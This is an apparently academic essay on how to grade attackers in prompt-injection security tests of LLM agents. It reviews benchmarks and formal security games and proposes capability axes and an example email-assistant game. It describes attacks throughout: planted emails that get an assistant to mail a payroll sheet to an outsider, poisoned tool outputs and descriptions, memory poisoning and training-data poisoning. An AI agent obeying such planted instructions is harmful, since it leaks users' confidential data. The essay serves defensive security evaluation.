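Finally, the adversary always writes the prompt, whereas in an indirect injection an innocent user writes it and the attacker can only poison the context. A proof still covers this case, because a bound on every adversary's advantage also applies to adversaries who write innocent prompts. In a test, however, if an attacker who controls both the prompt and the context succeeds, the tester can't tell whether controlling the context alone would have been enough.

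### An honest user and a matched baseline

*AgentSecBench*, by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, keeps the user honest. The adversary can write retrieved documents and tool outputs, but can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the defence. The benchmark has three games:

- In the instruction game, the user asks for a summary of a document. The adversary has added an instruction to output a certain marker, and wins if the marker appears in the response.
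- In the retrieval game, the context mixes one customer's records with another's, which the user has no right to see. The adversary wins if the response contains a secret string from the second customer's records.
- In the tool game, the user permits one tool and a tool output asks for a different one. The adversary wins if the model selects the forbidden tool.

Every adversarial input has a benign twin with the same request and permitted content, but without the planted instruction or secret. The advantage is the violation rate on the adversarial inputs minus the rate on their twins. This avoids the problem with completeness because the baseline comes from specific, harmless inputs.

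The experiment used eight tasks per game, two small open models (Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B) and six defence settings. With both versions of each task, that makes 576 runs. Each entry below is the number of violations in 16 adversarial runs, eight for each model.

| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Boundary markers around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
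| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Removal of the other customer's records | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary markers, which tell the model to treat the enclosed text as data, did worse overall than no defence. But each game had only eight pairs per model, and by a bound given in the paper, a tester needs about 185 independent pairs to be 95% confident that a measured advantage is within 0.2 of the true one. The instruction game provides almost no evidence of how well the defences work, because the attack failed in all 16 undefended runs.

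Besides the advantage, Alpay and Alpay report channel closure, which is whether the defence removed the marker or forbidden tool name before the model saw the input. The boundary markers never remove either, while the filter did so in 26 of its 48 adversarial runs, none of which ended in a violation. In the other 22, the model could still see the planted text, and 2 ended in a violation. When the channel is open, a low violation rate reflects how this model responded to these inputs. When it is closed, the model could violate the rule only by coming up with the same string itself, which is very unlikely if the string is random.

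No violation occurred on any of the 288 benign twins, so subtracting the baseline changed nothing. This is unsurprising, since a model is very unlikely to write a random string it hasn't seen. A baseline matters when an agent might commit the violation by mistake, such as by sending a file to the wrong person.

The random strings make scoring exact, but they also narrow the violation predicate. A model that paraphrases the second customer's secret doesn't count as having leaked it. The adversary is also weak, because it plants only one piece of text per task and can't revise it. A violation therefore proves that the system is insecure in that game, while a clean score only means that it withstood this static attack.

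### Deciding what counts as a win

For a real agent, the same action can be a leak in one run and a service in another. Mailing the payroll sheet to an accountant is fine if the user asked for it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore judge each action together with its context, which includes the user's request, everything the agent has done so far, its stored memory, the sources it can authenticate, and a map of who may send information to whom. An action is secure if it has four properties:

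- Task alignment: the user's objective is one that the agent may pursue, and the run as a whole still serves it.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves the objective.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user.
- Data isolation: the information goes only where the permissions allow.

Checking these properties requires five "oracle functions". One extracts the objective from the user's request, and two others judge whether the run and the action serve it. The fourth identifies which inputs caused the action, and the fifth traces where those inputs came from. These oracles help the referee, unlike those in the encryption games, which help the adversary. Siu and colleagues use these idealised oracles to state what a perfect referee would need to know, and expect real systems to approximate them, for instance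 with a language model as judge.

When the email assistant sends the payroll sheet to the outsider, the perfect referee finds that a sentence in an email from an unauthenticated source caused it to do so, and that sending the sheet doesn't help to summarise the mail. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as this combination of an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. Both parts are necessary because agents often have good reason to follow strangers' instructions. If the user says "follow this recipe", the agent should use the recipe's oven temperature.

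Their formula for combining the four properties has a flaw, though. To allow for the recipe, it permits an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective. But it also requires every action to serve the objective, so any action that meets this requirement also passes the source test, and source authorization never rules anything out. In the paper's own example, a shopping assistant follows an instruction on a recipe page about which of the user's payment cards to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also say that the purchase serves the user's objective, which means it passes the source test. A tester could avoid this problem by judging the choice of card separately from the purchase.

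*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and has the same permissions but never obeys untrusted content. The adversary has found a leak if its view of the agent's behaviour depends on the user's secrets. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever the adversary can tell two secrets apart by attacking it, the adversary could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent.

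Suppose a user has authorised an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker plants an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. This isn't a leak by Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the planted instruction also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, disclosing the code is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

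The comparison allows proofs about whole classes of attack. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, the surrounding software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers any planted instructions, provided that each one triggers a single tool call and that neither the secrets nor which calls the software blocks affects when the model obeys. The email assistant would lose the ability to send mail as soon as it opened the inbox. Relative security doesn't measure that loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too, so software that blocked every tool call would trivially pass.

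The definition can also allow too much to leak. For example, a service might tell anyone whether their guess at a PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once adds no new leak under Dongol's definition. Dongol points this out and notes that the reference agent's inputs must not depend on the secret if the definition is to limit what one query reveals. The approach also applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

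### Sessions and feedback

Unlike these games, *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a fixed number of tries with feedback after each. Its basic unit is the session, a series of prompts in which the attacker sees the response to each before writing the next. A session counts as a success for the attacker if any prompt works, even if earlier ones failed. The attacker failure rate is the share of sessions in which no prompt works.

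The data came from an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Over about five weeks in late 2024, players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,239 sessions, or nearly eight per session. The chatbot had no tools, so this wasn't a test of agents, but the scoring was unusually reliable because a player had to enter the correct password to win.

The model also includes sessions with ordinary users, and the session completion rate is the share of these in which the defence blocks nothing. A developer can combine security (the share of attackers stopped) and utility (the session completion rate) into one score, (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility, where λ is the weight given to utility. Suppose one defence stops 90% of attackers and has a 70% session completion rate, while another stops 80% and has a 95% completion rate. With equal weights, the second scores higher, at 0.875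 to 0.80. If λ is 0.1, the first scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.815.

The measured utility depended heavily on who the ordinary users were. Pfister and colleagues tried 1,000 general chatbot prompts and 60 legitimate prompts written to look suspicious, and for most defences the two sets gave very different completion rates. Any baseline taken from benign runs also depends on the choice of users. A test of the email assistant with a quiet inbox and simple requests will find fewer accidental leaks than one in which the user forwards files all day.

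Treating the session as the unit also suggested a defence, because an attacker's early failures often look suspicious even if the prompt that finally works doesn't. The researchers simulated a rule that ended a session after their strongest combination of defences had blocked three prompts. The rule stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had caught when judging prompts one at a time, but it also cut off some legitimate users.

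*CoER* (2026) places this back-and-forth within a single agent run. The attacker can write only at certain places in the tools' outputs, once at each. When the agent reaches one, the attacker sees the visible record of what the agent has done, the surrounding text and its own earlier attempts, then decides what to insert. In the email assistant's inbox, these places might be three messages from the same outsider, and the attacker would write the second after seeing how the assistant reacted to the first. These rules therefore set the attacker's context control and interaction budget, which the AIOracle flags do not specify.

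### The email assistant's game

A complete game for the email assistant can take the honest user and matched baseline from *AgentSecBench*, and a violation predicate that depends on the user's request, as Siu and colleagues recommend. The assistant can read the inbox, open the payroll sheet and send mail. This is the adversary profile for one simple attacker, an outsider with a prewritten email:

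| Power | What this adversary gets |
|---|---|
| Write | One email to the user's inbox |
| Control | None of the assistant's tools |
| See | Nothing after the email is sent |
| Know | The user's address, and what the three tools do |
| Spend | One attempt per inbox |

The game then has six steps:

1. The challenger draws a user's request and an inbox from a prepared collection. Some requests are only for a summary of the mail, and others also ask the assistant to send the payroll sheet to a named colleague. The challenger fills the sheet with fresh figures, so that they are easy to recognise if they turn up elsewhere.
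2. The adversary writes its email without seeing the request, the rest of the inbox or the system prompt.
3. The challenger makes two copies of the inbox. It adds the adversary's email to one, and an ordinary email of similar length from the same address to the other.
4. The challenger runs the assistant on each copy with the same request, until the assistant finishes or has taken 30 steps.
5. The challenger applies the violation predicate to both runs: did the assistant send any of the sheet's figures to an address that the user hadn't named?
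6. The adversary wins if the answer is yes for the copy with its email. A yes for the other copy counts towards the baseline.

Suppose the challenger plays 200 adversarial runs and 200 benign runs of this game. The assistant leaks the sheet in 18 of the adversarial runs and in 2 of the benign runs, where it sent the sheet to the wrong contact. The ASR is 18/200 = 0.09 and the baseline is 2/200 = 0.01, so the advantage is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The formula from the privacy games, which also divides by 1 − 0.01, gives 0.081.

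The result means the same thing as in the coin games. If adversarial and benign runs are equally common, someone who guesses "adversarial" whenever the sheet leaks and "benign" otherwise is right 54% of the time, and 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08.

The advantage of 0.08 is for one particular adversary. A cryptographic definition would use the largest advantage that any adversary with the same profile could achieve, and 0.08 is only an estimate of a lower bound on that. The challenger should also record how often the assistant completed the user's request.

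The script depends on the adversary profile. To test an attacker with fifteen tries, the challenger would repeat steps 2 to 5 up to fifteen times for each inbox. After each try, it would show the adversary what the assistant did, and it would count a win if any try succeeded. The benign side would also need fifteen runs. If the assistant sends the sheet to the wrong contact in 1% of ordinary runs, and these mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one in fifteen runs is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. With only one benign run, most of those accidents would be wrongly attributed to the attacker.

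## Which capabilities should the grades measure?

The profile of the email assistant's attacker has five rows, and a tester could add others, such as computing power. But every row that becomes a graded axis multiplies the number of profiles. Five axes with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 profiles, and few testers will run an agent through 243 games. A row should therefore become an axis only if testers can set its level, real deployments differ on it, and results depend on it.

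The choice of axes also affects how people argue about defences. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, people who disagree about whether a defence works often have different attackers in mind. These are the main candidates for axes on which attackers could differ:

| Axis | Levels, from weaker to stronger |
|---|---|
| Context control | Larger and larger sets of writable channels, such as email, then email and shared files |
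| Tool control | No tool; a tool's outputs; its outputs and description; its code |
| Interaction budget | More attempts, more turns in each session, more sessions |
| Feedback | Nothing; stray traces; whether each attempt worked; a transcript; signals from inside the model |
| Knowledge | Nothing; the general design; exact details (separately for the model, the defence and the user's task) |
| Persistence | Effects end with the session; effects carry over into later sessions |
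| Compute and skill | More computing time; better attack programs or people |
| Training access | None; some of the training data; the model's weights |

### Context control

Context control is the set of input channels that the attacker can write to. For the email assistant, these could include emails, attachments, files on a shared drive, the assistant's memory and the user's own message. One attacker has more context control than another if the first can write to every channel the second can, plus at least one more. Someone who can only send email and someone who can only edit shared files aren't comparable, because each can write to a channel that the other can't.

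A single extra channel can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the assistant checks every recipient of the payroll sheet against a staff list on the shared drive. An outsider who can only send email fails this check, but a former contractor who can still edit the shared drive can pass it by adding their own address to the list before sending the same email.

Deployments differ in where the attacker can put text. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) assumes a student who wants the full solution to a programming exercise. The student can type into the chat but can't plant text in documents, the reverse of the outsider who emails the assistant. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, the attacker prepares material in advance, such as a public software project's README or a third-party service's error message.

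Some threat models are vaguer. In both *Adaptive Evaluation* and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes an injection detector, the attacker controls "at least one" channel from a list. This covers many different attackers. Testers should name the channels, because a test in which the attacker only wrote emails provides little evidence of what the contractor could do with the shared drive.

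The grades may also need to specify what the attacker can do within a channel. *INFUSE* distinguishes adding text at the start, in the middle or at the end from replacing the content altogether. Someone who can only add to a shared document can't remove the line saying that payroll data is confidential. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) limits attackers to less than half of the sources. This limit is sensible for an agent that compares many sources before answering, but it doesn't help an assistant that acts on a single email.

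The strongest attacker on the scale is the one in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), who can insert any text into the agent's context. The threat model assumes that this gives the attacker full control over which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. Testing a model against this attacker is pointless because the attacker controls its tool calls by assumption. But the assumption is useful for checking the software around the model. If that software lets the assistant send mail only to colleagues, even a fully hijacked assistant can't send the payroll sheet directly to an outsider.

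### Tools the attacker controls and tools the agent holds

In a threat model, "tool access" can mean that the attacker controls a tool the agent uses, that the agent holds tools worth hijacking, or that the attacker has an account and can call the tools directly. Only the first is tool control, and *The Stochastic Deputy* lists the third as a separate power.

Suppose the email assistant gets a translation tool run by another company. An attacker who controls the tool's outputs can return false translations that contain instructions. An attacker who also controls the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding which tool to call, can influence runs in which the assistant would otherwise have ignored the tool. An attacker who controls the tool's code receives whatever the assistant passes to it. If the user asks for a translation of the payroll sheet, this attacker gets the figures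 even though the model did nothing wrong.

The step up to code therefore changes what a test measures. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. It separates attacks that the model can see in its context from attacks that it cannot see. In one example, a malicious server reports success while opening remote access to the user's machine. In another, the attacker redirects a network connection, which worked with every model. Such results show a weakness in the system, but not whether the model can resist manipulation.

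Tool control can also be limited in quantity. The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* (2026) sits between one agent and its tools, reads the traffic in both directions, and may replace a fixed number of tool outputs per run. Any control over outputs also gives the attacker some context control, because the outputs enter the agent's context. But an attacker can have some context control without tool control. For example, someone who sends an email writes one item that the inbox tool will return, but can't hide everyone else's mail.

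The agent's tools belong in the description of the system, not in the attacker's grade. Suppose a developer gives the email assistant a tool for making bank payments. An outsider can still only send email, but a successful attack could now cost the company much more. If the agent's tools counted towards the attacker's grade, the outsider's grade would rise even though the outsider had gained no new power. The "lethal trifecta" mixes the attacker's capabilities with the system's. Only one of its conditions, reading untrusted content, gives an attacker a channel, and the others describe what the agent can do.

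An attacker may not need to control any tools if the agent's own tools can send the data out. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The context included a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the attacker could influence only a memo about the task. In 40 of the 90 sessions with an explicit privacy policy, the model put information into the call that the policy prohibited. The researchers captured these calls without sending them, so the experiment measured what the models tried to disclose. They describe a stronger adversary who could also define a malicious tool or change the fields that a tool accepts.

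### Attempts, turns and sessions

The interaction budget has three parts, and a phrase like "ten rounds" can leave it unclear which one is meant. An attempt is one complete try at the goal. A turn is one exchange within an attempt, in which the attacker acts and the agent responds. A session is a period of use that starts with a fresh context, except for anything the agent has kept in memory.

Extra attempts are the simplest capability to understand. Team B's attacker got fifteen attempts and Team A's got one. Extra turns let an attacker build on earlier exchanges. If the email assistant answers routine mail by itself, an outsider could ask a harmless question, get a reply, and then make the real request in the same thread. An attacker with fifteen attempts can't do this if each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the inbox.

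But a fresh copy also helps the attacker. Failed emails disappear, so they can't alert the user or the security software. On a live system they accumulate and can trigger a defense, such as the simulated rule that ended a session after three blocked prompts. A tester who reports fifteen attempts should say whether the inbox was reset between them.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) shows that the number of attempts can differ from the number of turns. Its attacker has a limited number of queries, but each query can contain a conversation of several turns, sent at once through an API. With this access, the attacker can write the model's side of the earlier conversation as well as their own, which a person typing into a chat window can't do. These simulated turns are a form of context control, because they give the attacker another channel to write to.

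The interaction budget meets all three criteria. Testers can set it with a counter. A public chatbot may allow thousands of attempts, while a company's mail system may block a sender after a few. Results depend on it too, as the gap between Anthropic's per-attempt and per-scenario rates showed.

### What the attacker sees and knows

Feedback is what the attacker learns after acting. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), the attacker runs a website and places a link to it on a page that a browsing agent visits. The attacker sees which of the site's pages the agent requests, in what order and when, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The automated attacker in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gets much more feedback. After each attempt, it learns whether the attack worked and receives a transcript with the user's request, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the visible replies.

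Neither attacker can see inside the model, so researchers would usually call both "black-box". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classed 28 of 37 papers on injection attacks this way. But the label doesn't specify what an attacker can observe. Some attackers in those papers saw only whether an attack had succeeded, while others saw scores, full text, logs or the effects of the agent's actions.

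For the email assistant, a transcript would help an attacker more than a yes-or-no signal. An outsider who wants the payroll sheet always knows when an attempt has worked, because the sheet arrives. After a failure, the outsider can't tell whether the assistant ignored the email or opened the sheet and then refused to send it. A transcript would show which part of the attack needs work. An attacker who wants a file deleted might not even learn of a success, so the feedback an attacker gets without being given a signal or transcript depends on the goal.

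Attackers can also get feedback before they approach the target. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker submits packages of reusable instructions, called skills, and has no contact with the victim's agent, but can first test the packages offline and get a report of each run. An outsider could also subscribe to the same email assistant as the victim, try a thousand emails on it, and send the victim only the best, so the victim's records would show one attempt. Testers should count practice runs separately from live attempts, much as Phan and Pointcheval counted decryption queries separately before and after the challenge.

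Knowledge is harder to grade because attackers can know about different things. Damianakis and Psounis tell their attacker the user's current task, but not the system prompt or the defences. The adaptive attacker in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* knows the defence but can't see the user's prompt. Each attacker knows something the other doesn't, so a single scale from black-box to white-box can't rank them. Grading knowledge of the model, the defence and the user's task separately avoids this problem.

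Knowing the user's task can help an attacker a great deal. An outsider who knows that the user is about to send the payroll sheet to an accountant can write an email that fits that request. The same email would look much more out of place if the user had asked for a summary of the morning's mail. Real attackers rarely know this much, but Damianakis and Psounis assume that the attacker knows the task because, once a model resists most prewritten attacks, the remaining question is whether any technique still works.

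Knowledge of the defence has useful intermediate levels. The attacker in *Beyond Pattern Matching* knows the detector's source code and thresholds, but not secrets specific to one deployment, such as planted strings that reveal a leak. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows the algorithm but not the key. Suppose the company adds an invented employee to the payroll sheet and blocks any outgoing mail that contains the name. Even an attacker who knows about this trap can't easily avoid it without the name, which would let them try to get the sheet without that row.

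Full knowledge of the model means having its weights, the numbers that training produced. With ordinary language models, an attacker can use the weights to calculate which changes to a text would make an attack more likely to work. He and colleagues note that this method doesn't directly apply to agents, because tool calls interrupt the calculation, so they tested only attacks that don't need it. Outside testers can't give an attacker this level of knowledge about a closed model, but anyone can for a model with public weights.

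With axes for feedback and knowledge, the grades don't need a separate one called "adaptive". One of the two kinds of adaptive attacker described by He and colleagues differs from a static attacker in knowledge, and the other differs in feedback and attempts. The axes can also affect each other. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, that attackers sometimes query a model to reconstruct it, then use what they learn for stronger attacks. An attacker with a large enough interaction budget can therefore gain knowledge that the profile didn't grant.

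### Memory, resources and training

An attack persists if it still has an effect after the session in which it arrived. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm. The harm can occur within a single model call, later in the same session, or in a later session, or the attack can lie dormant in the model's weights. If the email assistant saves a note from an outsider's message on Monday, the note could still affect how it handles the payroll sheet on Friday, even if the user has deleted the message.

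Testers can measure this. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an attacker who couldn't edit an agent's memory directly but could get instructions stored through ordinary interaction. They then cleared the conversation and gave the agent innocent tasks. Agents chose a risky tool in at least 97% of runs with the malicious memory and in none without it. Xu and colleagues count storing an instruction separately from its later effect, because a stored instruction that never changes the agent's behaviour isn't a successful attack.

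Even so, persistence probably doesn't need its own axis. It depends on whether the attacker can influence what the agent stores, how many sessions the game includes, and whether the tester keeps the memory between them. Context control covers the first, the interaction budget covers the second, and the third is a rule of the game. A tester who wipes the agent's memory after every session rules out persistent attacks, perhaps unintentionally.

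Compute is a better candidate. Cryptographers limit the adversary's running time, and testers of agents can do the same. The attacker in *ContextualJailbreak* uses two language models, one to write attacks and one to score the target's answers. Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers at equal compute instead of equal numbers of attempts, partly because two of the three competing attackers had been trained before the attack. Including training, their own attacker used 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt and the others used 2.9 to 14.5 seconds, a difference that counting only attempts would have hidden.

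Skill probably affects results as much as compute does, and different deployments face attackers of different skill. In the paper on educational tutors, for example, the expected attacker is a student with a deadline, and explicitly not a professional red-teamer or a state. But skill has no unit, so testers can't set its level. They can only report which attack program they used or whom they hired.

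Training access is a real threat, but few testers can include it in their tests. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy expired web domains that a published training dataset still links to, and put new content there. Testing this attack requires training a model on the altered data. The developer can do that, but a company that buys an email assistant can't, so training access makes sense as a separate test with its own profile. A test of the finished assistant can state that the attacker had no access to training.

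### Why the goal stays off the axes

Goldwasser and colleagues graded damage to a signature scheme separately from the attack that caused it. Grades for attacks on AI agents should likewise measure the attacker's powers separately from the attacker's goal. Suppose an outsider's email gets an assistant to send some reply in 30% of runs and the payroll sheet in 3%. The attacker has the same powers in both cases. If the goal counted towards the grade, a reader couldn't tell whether a low attack success rate came from a weak attacker or a difficult goal.

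Most goals also have no natural order. For example, nobody can say in general whether leaking a file is a stronger attack than deleting it. Chu includes the goal as one of four dimensions of an adversary, with the values confidentiality, integrity and availability, but calls this dimension unordered.

Some goals include others. The attacker in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* wants the harmful tool call to happen while the user's request appears to finish normally. Every secret leak is also a leak, so a tester who requires secrecy will never count more wins for the same attacker. The secrecy requirement belongs in the violation predicate, so that testers can run one attacker profile against several predicates and report a separate attack success rate for each.

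### What existing schemes grade

Several schemes already describe attackers on agents, and they overlap little. Chu gives each adversary a position, a level of knowledge, a goal and a degree of persistence. *Formal Threat Model for Agent Security Sandbox*, a project document for testing defences against indirect injection, uses codes such as K1_A0_S0 for knowledge, access and adaptiveness. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of attacker on OpenClaw, an agent framework that people use through messaging apps.

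| Scheme | What it grades or lists | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Chu | Position (outsider, legitimate user or supplier), knowledge, goal, and persistence (one interaction or many sessions) | Which channels the attacker can write to, feedback, number of attempts |
| *Formal Threat Model for Agent Security Sandbox* | Knowledge (K0–K2), access (A0–A2: one injection point, several, or persistent), adaptiveness (S0–S2) | Which channels, control of tool descriptions or code, malicious users, number of attempts |
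| Birhan and colleagues | Where the attack enters: the user's task, the client software, the tools and their servers, or the network | Any ranking, and common levels for knowledge, feedback and attempts |
| Deng and colleagues | Three profiles: someone who plants content, someone who supplies malicious plugins or tools, and a malicious user of a shared system | Feedback, number of attempts, knowledge of the defence |
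| Vassilev and colleagues | Control of training data, of resources the model reads and of the model itself; query access; knowledge; goals kept separate | Number of attempts, sessions and memory, tool control as a separate capability |

None of the five schemes records the number of attempts, although this is one of the easiest things for a tester to set. As a result, most of them don't clearly separate Team A's attacker, who sends one prewritten email, from Team B's, who gets fifteen tries and sees the result of each. Deng and colleagues' scheme classes both attackers as planting content, and Birhan and colleagues' scheme classes both as entering through a tool's output. Chu's persistence axis might separate them if fifteen emails count as a campaign, but not if persistence means a delay before the harm.

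The sandbox codes come closest. Team A's attacker is rated S0, meaning a fixed attack without feedback. S1 covers a person who sees only overall results and revises attacks by hand, and S2 covers a language model that sees each result and revises automatically. But a person who reads each result and rewrites the email fits neither. The access codes have a similar problem. If an email stays in the inbox and the assistant rereads it every morning, it counts as both a single injection point (A0) and a persistent one (A2).

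These overlaps arise because each code combines several powers. The sandbox document defines a "robustness gap" as the ASR at S2 minus the ASR at S0, to measure how much adaptive attacks weaken a defence. But an attacker who moves from S0 to S2 gains feedback, extra attempts and an automated attack program at once. If the ASR rises from 5% to 35%, the whole increase could come from the extra attempts. To find out, a tester would have to rerun the S0 test with as many attempts as the S2 attacker had.

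## Do the grades form a ladder?

A scale is easiest to use when it is a ladder, meaning that for any two attackers, one ranks above the other. Notions of encryption security don't form a ladder because IND-CCA1 and NM-CPA are incomparable. Attackers on agents don't form one either when testers grade more than one capability.

### Twenty-seven profiles, ninety ladders

Take three axes for the email assistant, with three levels each:

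| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context control | Email | Email and shared files | Email, shared files and the assistant's memory |
| Attempts | 1 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Feedback | None | Whether each attempt worked | A transcript of each attempt |

One profile is stronger than another if it is at least as strong on every axis and stronger on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order. We can write each profile as three digits, in the order of the table. Team A's attacker, who sends one prewritten email, is 000. Team B's attacker, who gets fifteen tries and sees what the assistant did each time, is 012. A former contractor who can still edit the shared drive but makes only one prewritten attempt is 100.

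Team B's attacker and the contractor are both stronger than Team A's attacker. Neither is stronger than the other, because the contractor can write to a channel that Team B's attacker can't, and Team B's attacker has more tries and more feedback.

Incomparable pairs are common. The grid has 3³ = 27 profiles, which make 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. On one axis, six ordered pairs of levels have a first level no higher than the second (0–0, 0–1, 0–2, 1–1, 1–2 and 2–2), so 6³ = 216 ordered pairs of profiles meet this condition on all three axes. In 27 of these, both profiles are the same. That leaves 189 comparable pairs, and the other 162, or 46%, are incomparable. With five axes of three levels each, 74% of pairs are incomparable.

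A tester can still build a ladder by climbing from 000 to 222 one level at a time. This takes six steps, two on each axis, in any order, so there are 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 possible ladders. Each includes seven profiles and leaves out the other 20. Publishing a single scale from level 1 to level 5 involves a similar choice, which includes a value judgement about which capability matters more. If level 2 adds attempts and level 3 adds shared files, the contractor with shared files but only one attempt has no level. That scale might suit a company with a public email address and no contractors, but not one with hundreds of former contractors.

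Adding up the digits doesn't avoid the judgement, because it treats a step on one axis as equal to a step on any other. Team B's attacker would score 3 and the contractor 1, even though the contractor can defeat some assistants that Team B's attacker can't. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, combines eight parameters, including attack complexity and the privileges required, into one severity level for each threat. These levels can help an organisation decide what to fix first, but it can't infer from them whether a system that withstands a severe attack also withstands a milder one.

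*Measuring Protocol Strength with Security Goals*, by Rowe, Guttman and Liskov, makes a similar objection to scoring the security of systems. It holds that one system is at least as secure as another only if every attack that works on the first also works on the second. Two systems are often vulnerable to different attacks, so any number that ranks all systems will probably misrepresent some of them.

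The same caution applies to averages over different attackers. The adversaries in the three games of *AgentSecBench* control different channels, so none is stronger than another. *AgentSecBench* includes a pooled figure for compact tables but treats the separate results as the ones that matter for security. Chu likewise does not rank six classes of actor, because a malicious operator and a malicious supplier, for example, attack different parts of the system and call for different controls.

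### More power never hurts an ideal attacker

Suppose profiles P and Q are comparable and Q is stronger. Let W(P) be the highest success rate that any attacker with profile P can achieve against a particular assistant. An attacker with Q can leave the shared files alone, stop after one attempt and ignore the transcript. Every attack available under P is also available under Q, so W(Q) is at least W(P). Because of this property, called monotonicity, a guarantee against every attacker with Team B's powers also holds against every attacker with Team A's.

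The proof requires the extra powers to be optional, but they aren't quite optional in the AIOracle game from *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. An adversary that may tamper with a round of training has to supply that round's data without seeing the data the challenger drew, so it can't return the original. It can draw a fresh dataset from the same sources in the same way, which is equivalent on average, but this works only if the rule against trivial wins doesn't penalise it for changing the data.

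Comparing grades also requires the rest of the game to stay the same. *Modeling and Analyzing Security in the Presence of Compromising Adversaries* (Basin and Cremers, 2010) notes that cryptographers' adversary models for key exchange are generally incomparable, often because of minor differences in the surrounding definitions. Two agent tests with different violation predicates have the same problem, even if one attacker is clearly stronger.

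Finally, the proof covers success rates but not advantages. Suppose an attacker with one attempt wins 90% of the time, and the assistant makes the same mistake in 1% of ordinary runs, so the advantage is 0.89. With fifteen attempts, the attacker wins at most 100% of the time, but the chance of at least one mistake in fifteen ordinary runs is about 14%, so the advantage is at most 0.86.

### Measured rates can fall

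W(P) is the success rate of the best possible attacker, but testers can only use attackers they can build or hire. A real attacker can do worse after gaining a power because it has more things to try.

For example, suppose an attack program has a list of 20 emails, of which two work, and tries ten of them at random. It finds at least one that works with probability 1 − (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or about 76%. The program then also gets access to the shared drive, which adds 60 possible attacks, none of which work. If it now tries ten of the 80 attacks at random, its chance falls to 1 − (70 × 69)/(80 × 79), or about 24%. The chance falls because the program wastes most of its tries on the new channel, even though the assistant is no safer than before.

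A capable search can also fail to find a stronger attack. In *ChronosAttack* (2026), the attacker controls the order in which an agent receives four observations from its tools, and tries to steer the agent towards a particular choice. One version of the attacker uses a fixed order, and an adaptive version searches for a better one. The adaptive attacker steered a model called Terra, which the fixed order hadn't. It moved Gemini and Qwen only about as far as the fixed order had, and found no stronger order for Claude, which already made the choice the attacker wanted without any attack. A tester who had only Gemini and Qwen might have concluded that searching adds nothing.

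Equal or falling rates are therefore weak evidence about the order of two profiles. (Testers can repair some of these results by letting the stronger attacker reuse the weaker one's attacks.)

### Implications and separations for agents

For agents, an implication between two profiles would be a proof that every assistant that withstands the first also withstands the second. Monotonicity gives such a proof for every comparable pair. A separation would be an assistant that withstands the first profile but not the second. Without separations, profiles that look incomparable could turn out to be equivalent, as IND-CCA2 and NM-CCA2 did.

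A hypothetical example appears to separate static attacks from adaptive ones. An assistant obeys every instruction it reads, but a filter blocks any text the filter has seen before, including every published attack. An attacker who sends a published email always fails, while one who rewords the email after the first failure always succeeds on the second try.

The example fails because a static attacker can also write a new email. A newly worded email gets through the filter on the first attempt, so 000, the weakest attacker profile in the grid, defeats the assistant. The example therefore distinguishes two attackers' habits but not two profiles. The attack success rate on a benchmark of published emails would still be 0%.

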